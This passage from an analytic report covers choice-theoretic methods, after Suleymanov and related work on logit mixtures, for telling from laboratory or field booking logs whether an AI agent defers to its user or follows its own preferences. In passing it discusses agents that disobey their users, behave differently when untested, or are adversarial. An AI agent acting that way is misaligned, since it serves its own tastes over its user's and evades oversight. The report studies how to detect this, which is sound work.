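Suleymanov's first theorem generalizes the earlier comparison of agents A and B. If the two records differ in at least one menu, the data identify $\alpha$ and, up to scale, $u$ and $v$. If the records never differ, the data identify only $u$. Together with the result on IIA, this leaves three cases.

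| Agent's record against the principal's | IIA violation by the agent? | What follows under LAM |
|---|---|---|
| Different in some menu | Yes | Misaligned, with $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Different in some menu | No | $\alpha=0$, and the agent's record gives $v$ directly |
| Same in every menu | No | Fully compliant, perfectly aligned, or both |

In the middle case, the records differ but there is no violation. The absence of a violation means that compliance is 0, compliance is 1, or the agent is aligned. Full compliance or alignment would have made the records equal, so compliance must be 0 and the agent is not aligned.

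Laboratory data with one principal can therefore prove an agent misaligned but can never prove it aligned. They can show that compliance is 0 or 0.99, but not that it is 1. A user would most like to learn that the agent shares her preferences or that it always defers to her, but the data can't distinguish between these two cases.

Chambers, Cuhadaroglu and Masatlioglu (2019), in *Behavioral Influence*, find the same exception in a model of two people who influence each other's choices. One of their illustrations is a group of delinquent high-school students. They may have sought each other out because they had similar inclinations, or some may be copying an influential member, and the right response depends on which explanation is true. The model can separate the two only if the students' choices differ somewhere. If two people choose identically, Chambers and colleagues write, only further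 information, such as how each person chooses in isolation, would distinguish identical preferences from pure imitation.

When the choices do differ, the recovered preferences can be very different from the observed choices. In another of the paper's examples, two colleagues choose between news sites. Dan visits the BBC 71% of the time and the Daily Mail 29%, while Bob visits them 78% and 22% of the time. After a third site, The Conversation, launches, Dan's shares become 60% for the BBC, 26% for the Daily Mail and 14% for The Conversation. These changes and the corresponding ones for Bob imply, under the model, that Dan himself prefers the Daily Mail and that Bob's behaviour influences Dan's choices five times as much as Dan's own tastes do. The same is true of Agent B when its compliance is 0.9, in that its choices hide its own preferences. On the three-hotel menu, it picks the harbour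 hotel 47% of the time, the garden hotel 33% and the station hotel 20%, which is the same order as the principal's and the reverse of its own.

Recovering agent B's preferences from that record would require very accurate data, because $\Delta$ and $\Phi$ are both below 0.01. If the analyst recorded agent B's harbour bookings from $\{x,y\}$ as 58.3% instead of the true 57.3%, the formula would give a compliance of zero (own calculation).

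### Tests that the data can fail

The formula gives a number for almost any pair of records, including those of an agent that works nothing like the one in LAM. Suleymanov therefore states five axioms about the records and proves in a second theorem that the data satisfy all five exactly when LAM could have produced them for some $u$, $v$ and $\alpha$. The axioms refer only to observed choices, so an analyst can use them to test whether the data are consistent with LAM.

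Two of these requirements concern the basic form of the data. The first, *positivity*, requires both parties to choose every option in every menu at least some of the time. The second requires the principal's choices to satisfy IIA, which the analyst can check before looking at the agent's choices. If the principal has chosen from only some of the menus, the results of Alós-Ferrer and Mihm help the analyst decide which menus could reveal a violation of IIA.

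*Proportionality*, the most demanding axiom, requires $\Delta$ to be the same multiple of $\Phi$ for every pair of options and every pair of menus containing them. Every comparison that shows an IIA violation must therefore give the same $\alpha$. If any comparison shows a violation, $\Phi$ must be zero in every comparison that doesn't. In the example, both usable comparisons gave $\alpha = 1/2$.

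*Bounded instability* keeps the recovered $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 by requiring $\Delta$ and $\Phi$ to have the same sign and, when $\Delta$ isn't zero, $\Phi$ to be larger in absolute value. *Bounded divergence* keeps the agent's own choice probabilities positive after the subtraction. An agent that defers half the time, for instance, must choose every option more than half as often as the principal does, because its deferred choices alone account for half. In the example, the lowest ratio of the agent's choice frequency to the principal's across all menus is two thirds, for harbour bookings on the three-hotel menu, so a recovered compliance of 0.7 would have been inconsistent with the observed choices.

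None of the axioms says that the agent's own choices follow a Luce rule, which the analyst never observes directly. Suleymanov shows that this follows from the others. Without assuming it, the agent's own instability is

$$\Delta(\rho^{AI})=(1-\alpha)^2\,\Delta(\rho^A)+\alpha\,\Phi(\rho^{AI},\rho^H)$$

Proportionality makes the left side equal to $\alpha\,\Phi(\rho^{AI},\rho^H)$, so the remaining term must be zero. Therefore $\Delta(\rho^A)$ is zero for every comparison, and the agent's own choices satisfy IIA.

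These tests are demanding, and most pairs of records would fail them. With three hotels, each record contains five free numbers, two from the three-hotel menu and one from each pair of hotels. LAM has to reproduce the ten numbers in the two records with five parameters: two utility ratios for each party, and compliance. With four hotels, by this report's count, it has to reproduce 34 numbers with seven parameters.

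The model of Chambers and colleagues gives an example of a failure. They assume that a person adds some multiple of the other's probability of choosing each option to their own weight for it, then chooses in proportion to the totals. The result is again a mixture of two Luce rules, but the mixing weights depend on the menu. Suppose the agent's weights $v$ are proportional to $(1,2,3)$ and scaled to sum to 1, and it adds the principal's choice probabilities to them at full strength, while she ignores the agent. The agent then follows her rule more often when its own weights for the options on the menu have a smaller sum. It follows her rule 50% of the time on the three-hotel menu, 67% on $\{x,y\}$, 60% on $\{x,z\}$ and 55% on $\{y,z\}$.

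An analyst who wrongly applied LAM to this agent would find the following (own calculation):

| Options compared across the three-hotel menu and the pair | Recovered $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Harbour and garden | −1 |
| Garden and station | 0.6 |
| Harbour and station | 1 |

The three values disagree, and only 0.6 lies strictly between 0 and 1. An analyst who compared only the garden and station hotels would report a compliance of 0.6 and see no sign of a problem. So $\alpha$ is worth computing from every available comparison, even though one is enough in theory.

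Chambers and colleagues give axioms that serve a similar purpose for their model. A ratio computed from the two records must be constant across options and menus, nonnegative, and small enough that a person's own weights don't become negative. The records can therefore fit one account of influence better than the other, and the analyst doesn't have to assume that compliance is the same in every menu.

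Passing all five axioms shows only that LAM could have produced the data, and other processes may produce the same data. An agent that copies the principal passes trivially, since $\Delta$ and $\Phi$ are then zero everywhere.

### A second principal

When the two records are equal, the analyst can give the same agent a second principal with different preferences. LAM doesn't require the principal to be a person, so this one can be synthetic. The analyst makes up a set of utilities $u'$, generates choices from them, and gives the agent those choices as examples to work from.

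If $v$ and $\alpha$ stay the same for both principals and the agent copies both exactly, only full compliance ($\alpha=1$) explains the two records. This is an inference from Suleymanov's theorem, not a result that Suleymanov states. Copying the first principal exactly requires that $\alpha=1$ or that $v$ is a multiple of $u$, and copying the second exactly requires that $\alpha=1$ or that $v$ is a multiple of $u'$. Since $u$ and $u'$ are not multiples of each other, $v$ can't be a multiple of both, so $\alpha=1$.

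If the agent's choices match the principal's when it works for the original principal but not when it works for the synthetic one, the theorem's main case applies. For example, agent A has the same preferences as the original principal and a compliance of 0.9, so its choices for her match hers exactly. A synthetic principal with utilities $(1,2,3)$ picks the harbour hotel over the station hotel 25% of the time. When agent A works for this principal, it picks the harbour hotel $0.9\times0.25+0.1\times0.75=30\%$ of the time. Because these rates differ, the analyst can recover both the agent's compliance and its preferences, and so can establish that it is aligned with the original principal.

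A theorem about human imitation supports a simpler version of this design. Ye (2026), in *Aspiration-Weighted Influence*, models people who follow an influencer, such as an amateur photographer who watches professionals. When follower and influencer choose from the same menu, the follower's choice probabilities are a weighted average of the influencer's and the follower's own, just as in LAM. Ye proves that if the influencer's behaviour changes while the follower's tastes and susceptibility stay the same, the strength of influence is the shift in the follower's choices divided by the shift in the influencer's. With two principals in place of two phases of an influencer, this becomes

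$$\alpha=\frac{\rho^{AI}_2(x,S)-\rho^{AI}_1(x,S)}{\rho^{H}_2(x,S)-\rho^{H}_1(x,S)}$$

The agent's own preferences contribute equally to both of its records, so they cancel in the subtraction. For agent A, the choice between the harbour and station hotels gives $(0.30-0.75)/(0.25-0.75)=0.9$.

The formula needs only one menu, which can be a pair, and it doesn't depend on IIA violations. It is also much less sensitive to errors than the single-principal formula. With the same two principals and a compliance of 0.9, agent B picks the harbour hotel over the station hotel 70% of the time for one principal and 25% for the other. If the analyst recorded the first figure as 71%, the recovered compliance would be 0.92 (own calculation). With the single-principal formula, an error of the same size could change the recovered compliance from 0.9 to zero. An analyst who can run experiments should probably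 vary the principal as well as the menu.

Once $\alpha$ is known, the agent's own choice probabilities follow by subtraction, as before. This step requires $\alpha < 1$ in Ye's result, as in Suleymanov's, because the formula divides by $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha = 1$, the agent always defers, and adding more principals won't reveal its own preferences.

Further principals do help test the assumption that $v$ and $\alpha$ stay fixed, since Ye shows that every pair of influencer behaviours must give the same strength of influence. Suppose a third principal is equally likely to pick the harbour or the station hotel. Agent B should then pick the harbour hotel 47.5% of the time. If it picked it 60% of the time, comparing the third principal with the first would give a compliance of 0.4, but comparing it with the second would give 1.4, so the analyst would have to conclude that the agent treats its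 principals differently.

This could easily happen with a language model. It might defer less to a principal whose tastes look artificial, or it might not have learned the synthetic principal's tastes well from the examples, in which case it would seem less compliant than it is. The principal's and agent's menus also have to match. Ye considers influencers who choose from options that their followers can't have, and the principal's example bookings might similarly include hotels that are now sold out. Suppose an agent draws from those bookings 90% of the time and from its own preferences otherwise, and starts again whenever it picks a sold-out hotel. If half of the example bookings are at sold-out hotels, only 82% of its final choices follow the principal (own calculation from Ye's formula). Its tendency to defer hasn't changed, but many of its attempts to defer fail, and each time it starts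 again it may draw from its own preferences instead.

An agent that takes on the preferences of whoever it works for is a harder problem. If $v$ became a multiple of $u$ for the first principal and of $u'$ for the second, the agent's choices would match each principal's exactly at any level of compliance, and observing more principals would not reveal the change in $v$. Such an agent violates the assumption that $v$ stays fixed, but its choices pass every test that the assumption implies. To distinguish it from a fully compliant agent, the analyst would need to see what it chooses when it acts for no one, which LAM treats as unobservable.

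## When only the agent's choices are observed

A log of an agent's work rarely includes the principal's own choices, because the principal delegated to avoid choosing. Suleymanov expects field data of this kind to be far more plentiful than laboratory data, and an agent may also behave differently when nobody is testing it. But without the principal's choices, the analyst has to recover the principal's utility, the agent's utility and the agent's compliance from the agent's choices alone.

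### The label swap

Carla flies a lot, and her agent books from four hotels: harbour $x$, garden $y$, station $z$ and airport $t$. Her utilities are $u=(1,2,4,5)$. The agent's own utilities are $v=(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$, which reverse her ranking, and its compliance is 3/4. (The numbers are from Suleymanov's second example.)

Ruth has the opposite tastes. Her utilities are $(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$, her agent's own are $(1,2,4,5)$, and her agent's compliance is 1/4. This swaps the two terms in the equation for LAM but leaves their sum unchanged, so Ruth's agent chooses each hotel from each menu as often as Carla's agent does. In general, $(u,v,\alpha)$ and $(v,u,1-\alpha)$ produce identical choice probabilities. Suleymanov calls this a *label swap*, and no amount of field data can rule it out.

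But Carla's agent matches her choices much more closely than Ruth's agent matches hers. When the choice is between the harbour and airport hotels, both agents book the harbour hotel one time in three. Carla would book it one time in six, so her agent is off by 17 percentage points. Ruth would book it five times in six, so hers is off by 50 points.

The analyst can still recover the two utilities as an unordered pair, with a weight attached to each. Here $(1,2,4,5)$ governs three quarters of the choices and $(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$ governs one quarter. Compliance is therefore known up to reflection about 1/2, so it is either 3/4 or 1/4. Any measure of similarity that treats the two utilities symmetrically has the same value whichever one is the user's, so the analyst can also recover the degree of misalignment. But how badly the agent serves its user depends on which utility is the user's, as Carla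 and Ruth show.

The same problem arises with mixtures of all kinds. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) recommends drawing conclusions only about the mixture as a whole, such as the weight of the component with the largest variance, and never about "component 1". Following that advice loses little when the numbering is arbitrary. In a log of delegated choices, however, one component is a person and the other is the software she uses, and the analyst may most want to know which is which.

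### An equation for each hotel

Suleymanov recovers the pair of utilities one hotel at a time. With the harbour hotel's utility set to 1 for both parties, the user's unknown utility for the garden hotel, $u(y)$, alone determines how often she would pick each hotel from $T=\{x,y\}$. The analyst can therefore try a value of $u(y)$ and check whether the agent's recorded choices are consistent with it.

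The test uses cross instability, the error made when the odds in one record predict choices in another. Let $S'$ be any menu that contains both the harbour and garden hotels, and use the agent's odds in $S'$ to predict the user's choices from $T$. Suleymanov's Proposition 3 gives the error:

$$\Gamma_{xy}(S',T\mid\rho^{AI},\rho^{H})=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{u(y)v(x)-u(x)v(y)}{u(T)\,v(S')}$$

The agent's observed choices follow a mixture of the user's Luce rule and the agent's own, with weight $1-\alpha$ on the agent's. The user's rule predicts her choices without error, so all the error in predicting them from the mixture comes from the agent's rule.

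When the analyst changes $S'$ and keeps $T$ fixed, only $v(S')$ changes on the right-hand side. So the reciprocal $1/\Gamma$ is the agent's own total utility for the menu $S'$, multiplied by a constant. Totals obey simple arithmetic:

$$v(\{x,y,z,t\})+v(\{x,y\})=v(\{x,y,z\})+v(\{x,y,t\})$$

Both sides count the harbour and garden hotels twice and the other two once. The reciprocals of the four cross instabilities must satisfy the same equation, which is Suleymanov's Proposition 4. (It requires all four to be nonzero.)

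Now write $\kappa$ for the trial value of $u(y)$. The cross instability for a menu $S'$ becomes $\rho^{AI}(x,S')\,\kappa-\rho^{AI}(y,S')$ divided by $1+\kappa$. The factor $1+\kappa$ is common to all four menus and cancels. With $S=\{x,y,z,t\}$, this leaves

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{AI}(x,S)\kappa-\rho^{AI}(y,S)}+\frac{1}{\rho^{AI}(x,T)\kappa-\rho^{AI}(y,T)}=\frac{1}{\rho^{AI}(x,S\setminus t)\kappa-\rho^{AI}(y,S\setminus t)}+\frac{1}{\rho^{AI}(x,S\setminus z)\kappa-\rho^{AI}(y,S\setminus z)}$$

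where $S\setminus t$ is the menu without the airport hotel and $S\setminus z$ the menu without the station hotel. Everything except $\kappa$ is in the log. Multiplying out the four fractions gives a cubic equation.

The true $u(y)$ is a root of this cubic, and so is $v(y)$, because the same derivation works with the two parties exchanged (Proposition 5). The cubic usually has a third root, which is a by-product of the algebra and corresponds to neither party.

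The case where the principal and the agent have the same odds between the garden and harbour hotels needs separate treatment. The agent's odds between them are then constant across menus, and the analyst can read the shared value directly from the log.

### The example in numbers

Carla's log gives these shares for the harbour and garden hotels in the four menus that contain both:

| Menu | Harbour | Garden | Odds, garden to harbour |
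|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x,y,z,t\}$ | 1/6 | 5/24 | 1.25 |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | 17/77 | 47/154 | 1.38 |
| $\{x,y,t\}$ | 7/32 | 23/80 | 1.31 |
| $\{x,y\}$ | 7/18 | 11/18 | 1.57 |

The odds change with the menu, so IIA fails. They always lie between the agent's own odds of 0.8 and Carla's odds of 2, but the analyst doesn't know those limits yet. Putting the shares into the equation gives

$$\frac{24}{4\kappa-5}+\frac{18}{7\kappa-11}=\frac{154}{34\kappa-47}+\frac{160}{35\kappa-46}$$

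with roots 2, 4/5 and 263/196 (about 1.34). Two of these three numbers are the true utilities, and the analyst has to find out which two.

Suleymanov does this by computing the compliance that each pair of roots implies. Take 2 and 4/5. A chooser with utility 2 for the garden hotel picks the harbour hotel from $\{x,y\}$ a third of the time, and a chooser with utility 4/5 picks it five ninths of the time. The observed share, 7/18, is three quarters of the way from 5/9 to 1/3, so the chooser with utility 2 has a weight of 3/4. The same calculation for every hotel and every pair of roots gives:

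| Hotel | Pair of roots | Implied $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 2 and 4/5 | 3/4 or 1/4 |
| Garden | 2 and 263/196 | 0.41 or 0.59 |
| Garden | 4/5 and 263/196 | −0.30 or 1.30 |
| Station | 4 and 2/5 | 3/4 or 1/4 |
| Station | 4 and 481/244 | 0.06 or 0.94 |
| Station | 2/5 and 481/244 | −0.02 or 1.02 |
| Airport | 5 and 1/5 | 3/4 or 1/4 |

(The airport hotel's cubic has 2 as its third root, but that value makes a denominator zero in the original equation, so the analyst discards it at once.)

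Compliance must lie between 0 and 1, which eliminates two of the pairs. It must also be the same for every hotel, since LAM has only one $\alpha$. All three hotels share only the value $\{3/4,1/4\}$, which leaves the true pairs. An analyst with a fifth hotel can instead derive the garden hotel's cubic again with different hotels in place of $z$ and $t$. The true utilities remain roots, while the false root generically changes.

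Suleymanov asserts that false roots generically fail the test of a common $\alpha$, but doesn't work out why. The example helps show the reason (own argument). The third root is a ratio of polynomials in the model's parameters, so false roots for two hotels pass the test exactly when those parameters satisfy a polynomial equation. Such an equation holds either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It fails in Carla's log, so it holds only on a set of measure zero.

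The analyst now has three pairs, $\{2,4/5\}$, $\{4,2/5\}$ and $\{5,1/5\}$, but doesn't know which values go together. The pairs allow eight candidate utility functions, including some, such as $(1,2,2/5,5)$, that are neither chooser's. Compliance also determines the correct matching. If the garden hotel's value of 2 belongs to the chooser with weight 3/4, then that chooser's value for the station hotel must be 4, since 2/5 would give a weight of 1/4. Likewise, the chooser's value for the airport hotel must be 5. The two utility functions are therefore $(1,2,4,5)$ with weight 3/4 and $(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$ with weight 1/4.

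### When compliance is one half

If the agent defers exactly half the time, this way of joining the values fails. Every assignment implies a compliance of 1/2, so all eight candidates remain. The theorem still holds because a single value of $\alpha$ has measure zero. Values near 1/2 also cause problems in practice. With a compliance of 0.52, the right and wrong assignments imply 0.52 and 0.48, and distinguishing them requires a long log.

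Choices between pairs of hotels aren't enough to identify the two parties' utilities. *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) constructs an example with a mixture of two Luce rules. Let both parties give the station hotel utility 1, and suppose the analyst has found that one party gives the harbour hotel 3 and the other gives it 1/3, and likewise for the garden hotel. Then either one party gives both hotels 3 and the other gives both 1/3, or each party gives 3 to a different hotel and 1/3 to the other. If the two parties' utilities have equal weight in the mixture, the agent splits every pair 50/50 in both cases. With all three hotels on offer, it picks the station hotel 37% of the time in the first case and 23% in the second (own calculation).

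Chierichetti and colleagues prove that when the two rules have equal weight, choices from menus of three options as well as two determine both utilities, up to a swap of the rules' labels. The proof assumes equal weights, but an analyst with four hotels can generically use the cubics to establish that the weights are equal before applying the result.

There is also a way to join the values that doesn't use $\alpha$ at all, and it comes from Suleymanov's own equation (own inference). The reciprocals are proportional to menu totals, so the analyst can compute them at each root and read off the totals:

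| Menu | $\kappa=2$ | $\kappa=4/5$ | $\kappa=263/196$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x,y\}$ | 6.0 | −3.3 | −11.2 |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | 7.3 | −7.8 | −111.8 |
| $\{x,y,t\}$ | 6.7 | −8.9 | 165.9 |
| $\{x,y,z,t\}$ | 8.0 | −13.3 | 65.3 |

At $\kappa=2$, adding the station hotel to $\{x,y\}$ raises the total by two ninths. This total belongs to the chooser whose garden value is the other root, 4/5. That chooser's total for $\{x,y\}$ is 1.8, so the station hotel's value is two ninths of 1.8, or 0.4. Adding the airport hotel to $\{x,y\}$ instead raises the total by one ninth, so its value is 0.2. The column for $\kappa=2$ therefore gives all four of this chooser's values, $(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$. In the same way, the column for 4/5 gives $(1,2,4,5)$.

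The false root is also easy to identify here, because its column mixes positive and negative numbers, which can't be totals of positive utilities. A false root may not produce mixed signs for every set of utilities, but an analyst with two complete utility functions can always check them against the rest of the log.

The method needs one hotel, besides the harbour hotel, that the two parties value differently. Chierichetti and colleagues' algorithm likewise looks for two items on which the choosers differ and uses them as "anchors" to attach all the others.

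### Four options and a violation of IIA

Suleymanov's third theorem combines these results. Suppose LAM generated the agent's choices and there are at least four options. If the choices violate IIA, the data generically identify $u$, $v$ and $\alpha$, up to scale and a label swap. If the choices satisfy IIA, then either the agent is perfectly aligned or its compliance is 0 or 1.

The argument needs four options because its equation compares menus with and without each of two further hotels. With three hotels, the log has five free numbers and LAM has five parameters, so no numbers are left over to check a solution. With four hotels, there are 17 numbers for seven parameters. Chierichetti and colleagues warn that such counts can mislead. They give two mixtures, both with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, that have the same choice probabilities on every menu of up to three options but differ on a menu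 of four. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, conjectures that four options always suffice if the weights are known, but a generic result does not depend on this conjecture.

Three hotels can sometimes still be enough. Agent B's record at half compliance, even without the principal's, fits only one pair of utilities, $(1,2/3,1/3)$ and $(1,2,3)$ with equal weights (own calculation). The principal's record was needed only to show which of the two utilities was the principal's and which was the agent's.

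The second half of the theorem describes a case in which the agent's choices alone don't reveal whether it is aligned with its user. Suppose the agent's odds of choosing the harbour hotel over the station hotel are 3 to 1 in every menu. The analyst can recover a utility function from this log by simple division, but the log may come from an agent that agrees with its user, one that always defers to her, or one that ignores her. In the last case, her preferences could be anything, and the analyst has no record of her own choices for comparison.

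Under LAM, an agent's consistency is no evidence of alignment, even if its odds of choosing one option over another stay the same from menu to menu. If those odds do shift, the agent violates IIA, which rules out alignment, as in the laboratory. So field data, like laboratory data with one principal, can show that an agent is misaligned but not that it is aligned.

### The principal as the agent sees her

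Even the negative result assumes that $u$ is the principal's actual utility. The analyst can recover from field data only the utility that the agent follows when it defers, which, as Suleymanov notes, is the principal's utility as the agent perceives it. If the agent has misread her, the recovered $u$ does not describe her preferences.

Suppose an agent always defers to its user but has her tastes backwards. Her true utilities for the harbour, garden and station hotels are $(1,2/3,1/3)$, but the agent believes they are $(1,2,3)$. From the full menu, it books the station hotel, her least favourite, half the time, whereas she would book it a sixth of the time. Its log satisfies IIA. An analyst who is confident that the agent usually does what it thinks the user wants can rule out an agent that ignores its user, which leaves perfect alignment or full compliance. Either conclusion would sound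 like good news to her, even though the agent has her preferences backwards.

The same thing happens at any level of compliance if an agent assumes its user shares its tastes. Its perceived $u$ then equals its $v$, its logged choices satisfy IIA, and the two recovered utilities coincide because both reflect the agent's own tastes.

The analyst can also mistake an aligned agent for a misaligned one. Suppose the agent's own preferences match the user's exactly, but it believes hers are $(1,2,3)$ and defers to that belief half the time. Its log is the same as agent B's at half compliance. The analyst would find two opposed utilities and report severe misalignment, although the agent's only error is its belief about the user's preferences. The user would be better off if the agent deferred less.

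Misperceptions like these can arise with ordinary agents too. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), the source of the lottery experiment described earlier, argues that delegation to AI creates misalignment even when agents have no preferences of their own, because people can't fully articulate what they want. A traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out. From the log, an analyst would infer that the agent puts a very low value on her time, but couldn't tell whether this was the agent's own preference or its reading of hers.

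Some evidence suggests that agents represent different users too similarly. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped design agents meant to answer as they would. The agents varied in how well they matched their own principals, and their answers were more alike than the humans' answers. They did best in scenarios where people mostly agreed, so an agent's description of its principal mattered less. The study attributes the similarity to training on shared data, later training that rewards qualities such as balance and reasonableness, or both.

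If that is right, the premise about $u$ is more worrying. The same training presumably also shapes what an agent would choose for itself, which would pull its beliefs about the user's preferences and its own preferences towards the same default. The recovered utilities would then be more alike than the user's and agent's actual preferences, especially for users with unusual tastes. The study doesn't test this, because it compared answers without trying to separate deference from the agents' own preferences. It also notes that some of the mismatch probably reflects ordinary variability in human and agent responses.

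### Breaking the label swap

The log gives two utilities with a weight for each, so one further fact can be enough to tell which utility is the user's and which is the agent's. Suleymanov mentions the easiest way to get such a fact, which is to assume it. If the analyst assumes that compliance is above 1/2, the utility with the larger weight is the user's. In Carla's log, this correctly identifies the user's utility as $(1,2,4,5)$.

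For a commercial agent that its developer trained to follow instructions, the assumption may seem safe. But it takes for granted part of what the analyst wanted to find out. Ruth's agent defers only a quarter of the time, and an analyst who assumes that it mostly defers will report a compliance of 3/4, give Ruth the agent's tastes and give the agent hers. The assumption is wrong exactly when the agent is mostly disobedient, and nothing in the log would reveal the error. (Assuming that $\alpha$ is below 1/2 also breaks the swap, and has the same weakness for an agent that mostly defers.)

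A few of the user's own choices are better evidence. The analyst only has to decide between two known candidates rather than estimate her utilities from scratch. Under the first candidate, she would pick the airport hotel over the harbour hotel five times in six, and under the second, one time in six. A single airport booking is therefore five times as likely under the first. If she makes five independent choices from this menu, the majority choice gives the right label 96% of the time (own calculation). The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the menu, though. She would pick the garden hotel over the harbour hotel 67% of the time under the first candidate and 44% under the second, so one garden booking favours the first by only 1.5 to 1.

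The principal's own choices can also test whether the agent has the right idea of her tastes, which no assumption about compliance can do. Suppose she booked the harbour hotel ten times in twenty when the alternative was the airport hotel. Neither candidate would fit, since a result that far from the prediction has a probability below 0.1% under either one (own calculation). The most likely explanation within the model would be that the agent follows a mistaken idea of her tastes. Five choices are enough to attach a label but not to detect such a mistake, because with so few the analyst can only pick whichever candidate is closer.

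When the user's choices are unavailable, the analyst may be able to compare two users of the same agent. This is an inference from Suleymanov's theorem, which covers a single log. Suppose Carla's agent also works for Tom, whose utilities are $(1,1/2,2,3/4)$. The two logs give:

| Log | Recovered utilities |
|---|---|
| Carla's | $(1,2,4,5)$ and $(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$ |
| Tom's | $(1,1/2,2,3/4)$ and $(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$ |

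If the agent's preferences are the same whoever it works for, its utility must appear in both logs. Only $(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$ does, so it is the agent's, and the remaining utilities belong to Carla and Tom. Once we know whose utility is whose, we also know how often the agent defers to each of them. The argument still holds if the agent defers to Carla 75% of the time and to Tom 40% of the time, because the comparison uses the utilities and not their weights.

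The comparison requires both logs to violate IIA and the two users to have different tastes. If Tom had Carla's preferences, both utilities would appear in both logs, and the analyst couldn't tell which was the agent's. Utilities estimated from real logs are also inexact, so the agent's utility will look similar but not identical in the two logs, and the analyst could mistake two users' similar tastes for it. Logs from more users help, because a utility that appears in fifty logs is unlikely to reflect tastes that all fifty users happen to share. The company that runs the agent can make this comparison because it has logs from many users, but a single user has only her own.

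The finding that agents answer too much alike also matters for this method. An agent with a single stereotype of travellers would follow it whenever it deferred, whether to Carla or to Tom. If its own preferences were also fixed, both utilities would recur. If its own preferences varied from user to user, only the utility based on the stereotype would recur, and the analyst would mislabel it as the agent's own. The analyst could detect the error from a few choices made by Carla and Tom themselves, as long as their tastes differ from the stereotype.

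## How many menus and observations are needed

The Luce rule is another name for the multinomial logit model, so under LAM the agent's choices are a mixture of two multinomial logits. Computer scientists had already studied how to separate the two utilities in such a mixture from a single record of choices, usually where the two components are groups of people. Chierichetti and colleagues use the example of academics choosing where to submit a paper. Computer-vision researchers pick the vision conference whatever else is on offer, and the others split among the machine-learning conferences. The data don't show which group an author belongs to, in the same way that an agent's log doesn't show whether it was deferring when it made a booking.

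### What each result requires

The results differ in which menus the analyst needs, and in whether the analyst must already know the weight on each component (here, compliance). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) settled a long-open case in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*. They proved that choices between pairs are generically enough for identification if there are at least five options, and that menus of three, without any pairs, are generically enough if there are at least four options.

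| Result | Menu sizes, with $n$ options | Minimum $n$ | Weight | Does the proof give a procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chierichetti and colleagues | 2 and 3 | 3 | must be 1/2 | yes |
| Tang | $n$ and $n-1$ | 3 | must be known | yes, under an unproved assumption |
| Zhang and colleagues, pairs | 2 | 5 | can be unknown | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, threes | 3 | 4 | can be unknown | no |
| Suleymanov | 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | can be unknown | yes, except at 1/2 |

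The result for equal weights has no exceptions, while the others hold only generically. But an analyst with a field log has no reason to assume equal weights, which would require compliance to be exactly 1/2. Tang remarks that the generic result still holds when the weight is unknown, but leaves open how to estimate the weight efficiently. Tang's procedure also relies on the conjecture that every mixture is identified once there are enough options.

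Zhang and colleagues allow for an unknown weight, but their proof only counts solutions. They write the choice probabilities as a system of polynomial equations, which always has at least two solutions, the true one and its label swap. They show that if one well-behaved numerical example has exactly two solutions, then almost every other case does too. Algebra software confirmed that there are exactly two for an example with five options, utilities of $(1,2,3,4,5)$ and $(1,8,9,3,2)$, and weights of 0.3 and 0.7. So the analyst knows that only one pair of utilities fits the log, but still has to search for it numerically. Suleymanov's cubic equations compute the pair directly but require larger menus.

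The number of menus required is manageable. For four hotels, Suleymanov's procedure uses seven menus, all containing the harbour hotel. Each additional hotel adds four menus, so ten hotels require 31 of the 1,013 possible menus (own count).

Whether the analyst chooses menus in advance or as results come in can matter more. Chierichetti and colleagues show that an analyst who uses small menus and fixes the whole list in advance may need on the order of $n^2$ menus. In their hard case, the weights are equal and the parties agree about every hotel except two. If those two hotels never appear on the same menu, the analyst can't tell from the log whether one party likes both or each party likes a different one. An analyst who can see early results before choosing more menus can find a hotel on which the parties differ, then offer the other hotels alongside it, which takes a number of menus proportional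 to $n$.

### Counting equations

Comparing unknowns with equations roughly shows where the minimum numbers of options come from. With $n$ options, each party has $n-1$ utility ratios, and compliance adds one more unknown, for a total of $2(n-1)+1$. As before, a pair contributes one free number to the log and a menu of three contributes two.

| Options | Unknowns | Equations from pairs | Equations from threes | Equations from all menus |
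|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 49 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 40 | 129 |

Pairs first provide enough equations at five options and threes at four, which are exactly the minimums that Zhang and colleagues prove.

Identification requires at least as many equations as unknowns. Four hotels offered only in pairs give six equations for seven unknowns, so typically a whole curve of utilities and compliance levels fits the log equally well. Pairs can also hide the fact that two sets of preferences are involved. A single Luce chooser with utilities $(7,8,7)$ would choose from every pair exactly as agent B does at half compliance (own calculation), so an analyst with only these pairs would see no violation of IIA and no sign of a second set of preferences. The difference appears only on the three-hotel menu, where the single chooser would pick the garden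 hotel 36.4% of the time and agent B picks it 33.3% of the time.

Even enough equations may not identify the two parties' preferences, because the equations can repeat each other. Zhang and colleagues generalize the earlier example in which pairs couldn't show whether the same party likes both the harbour and garden hotels. They replace the utilities of 3 and 1/3 with $t$ and $1/t$, and allow any number of other hotels with a utility of 1 for both parties. At equal weights the agent still splits every pair 50/50. A hundred hotels give 4,950 equations for 199 unknowns, but every equation describes the same 50/50 split. An adversarial agent at half compliance produces the same log, so the cases that pairs can't settle include some of the worst agents a principal could have.

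A small departure from equal weights removes the exact tie but doesn't help much. Let $t=3$ and raise compliance to 0.52. If the party with weight 0.52 likes both hotels, the agent picks the garden hotel over the station hotel 51% of the time. If that party likes only the harbour hotel and the other likes only the garden hotel, the figure is 49%. Separating these figures by two standard errors takes about 2,500 choices from this pair. On the menu of all three hotels, the station hotel's share is 36% in one case and 23% in the other, so about 50 choices are enough (own calculation). Choices from one well-chosen larger menu can therefore be far more informative than a long record of choices from pairs.

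### Other kinds of variation

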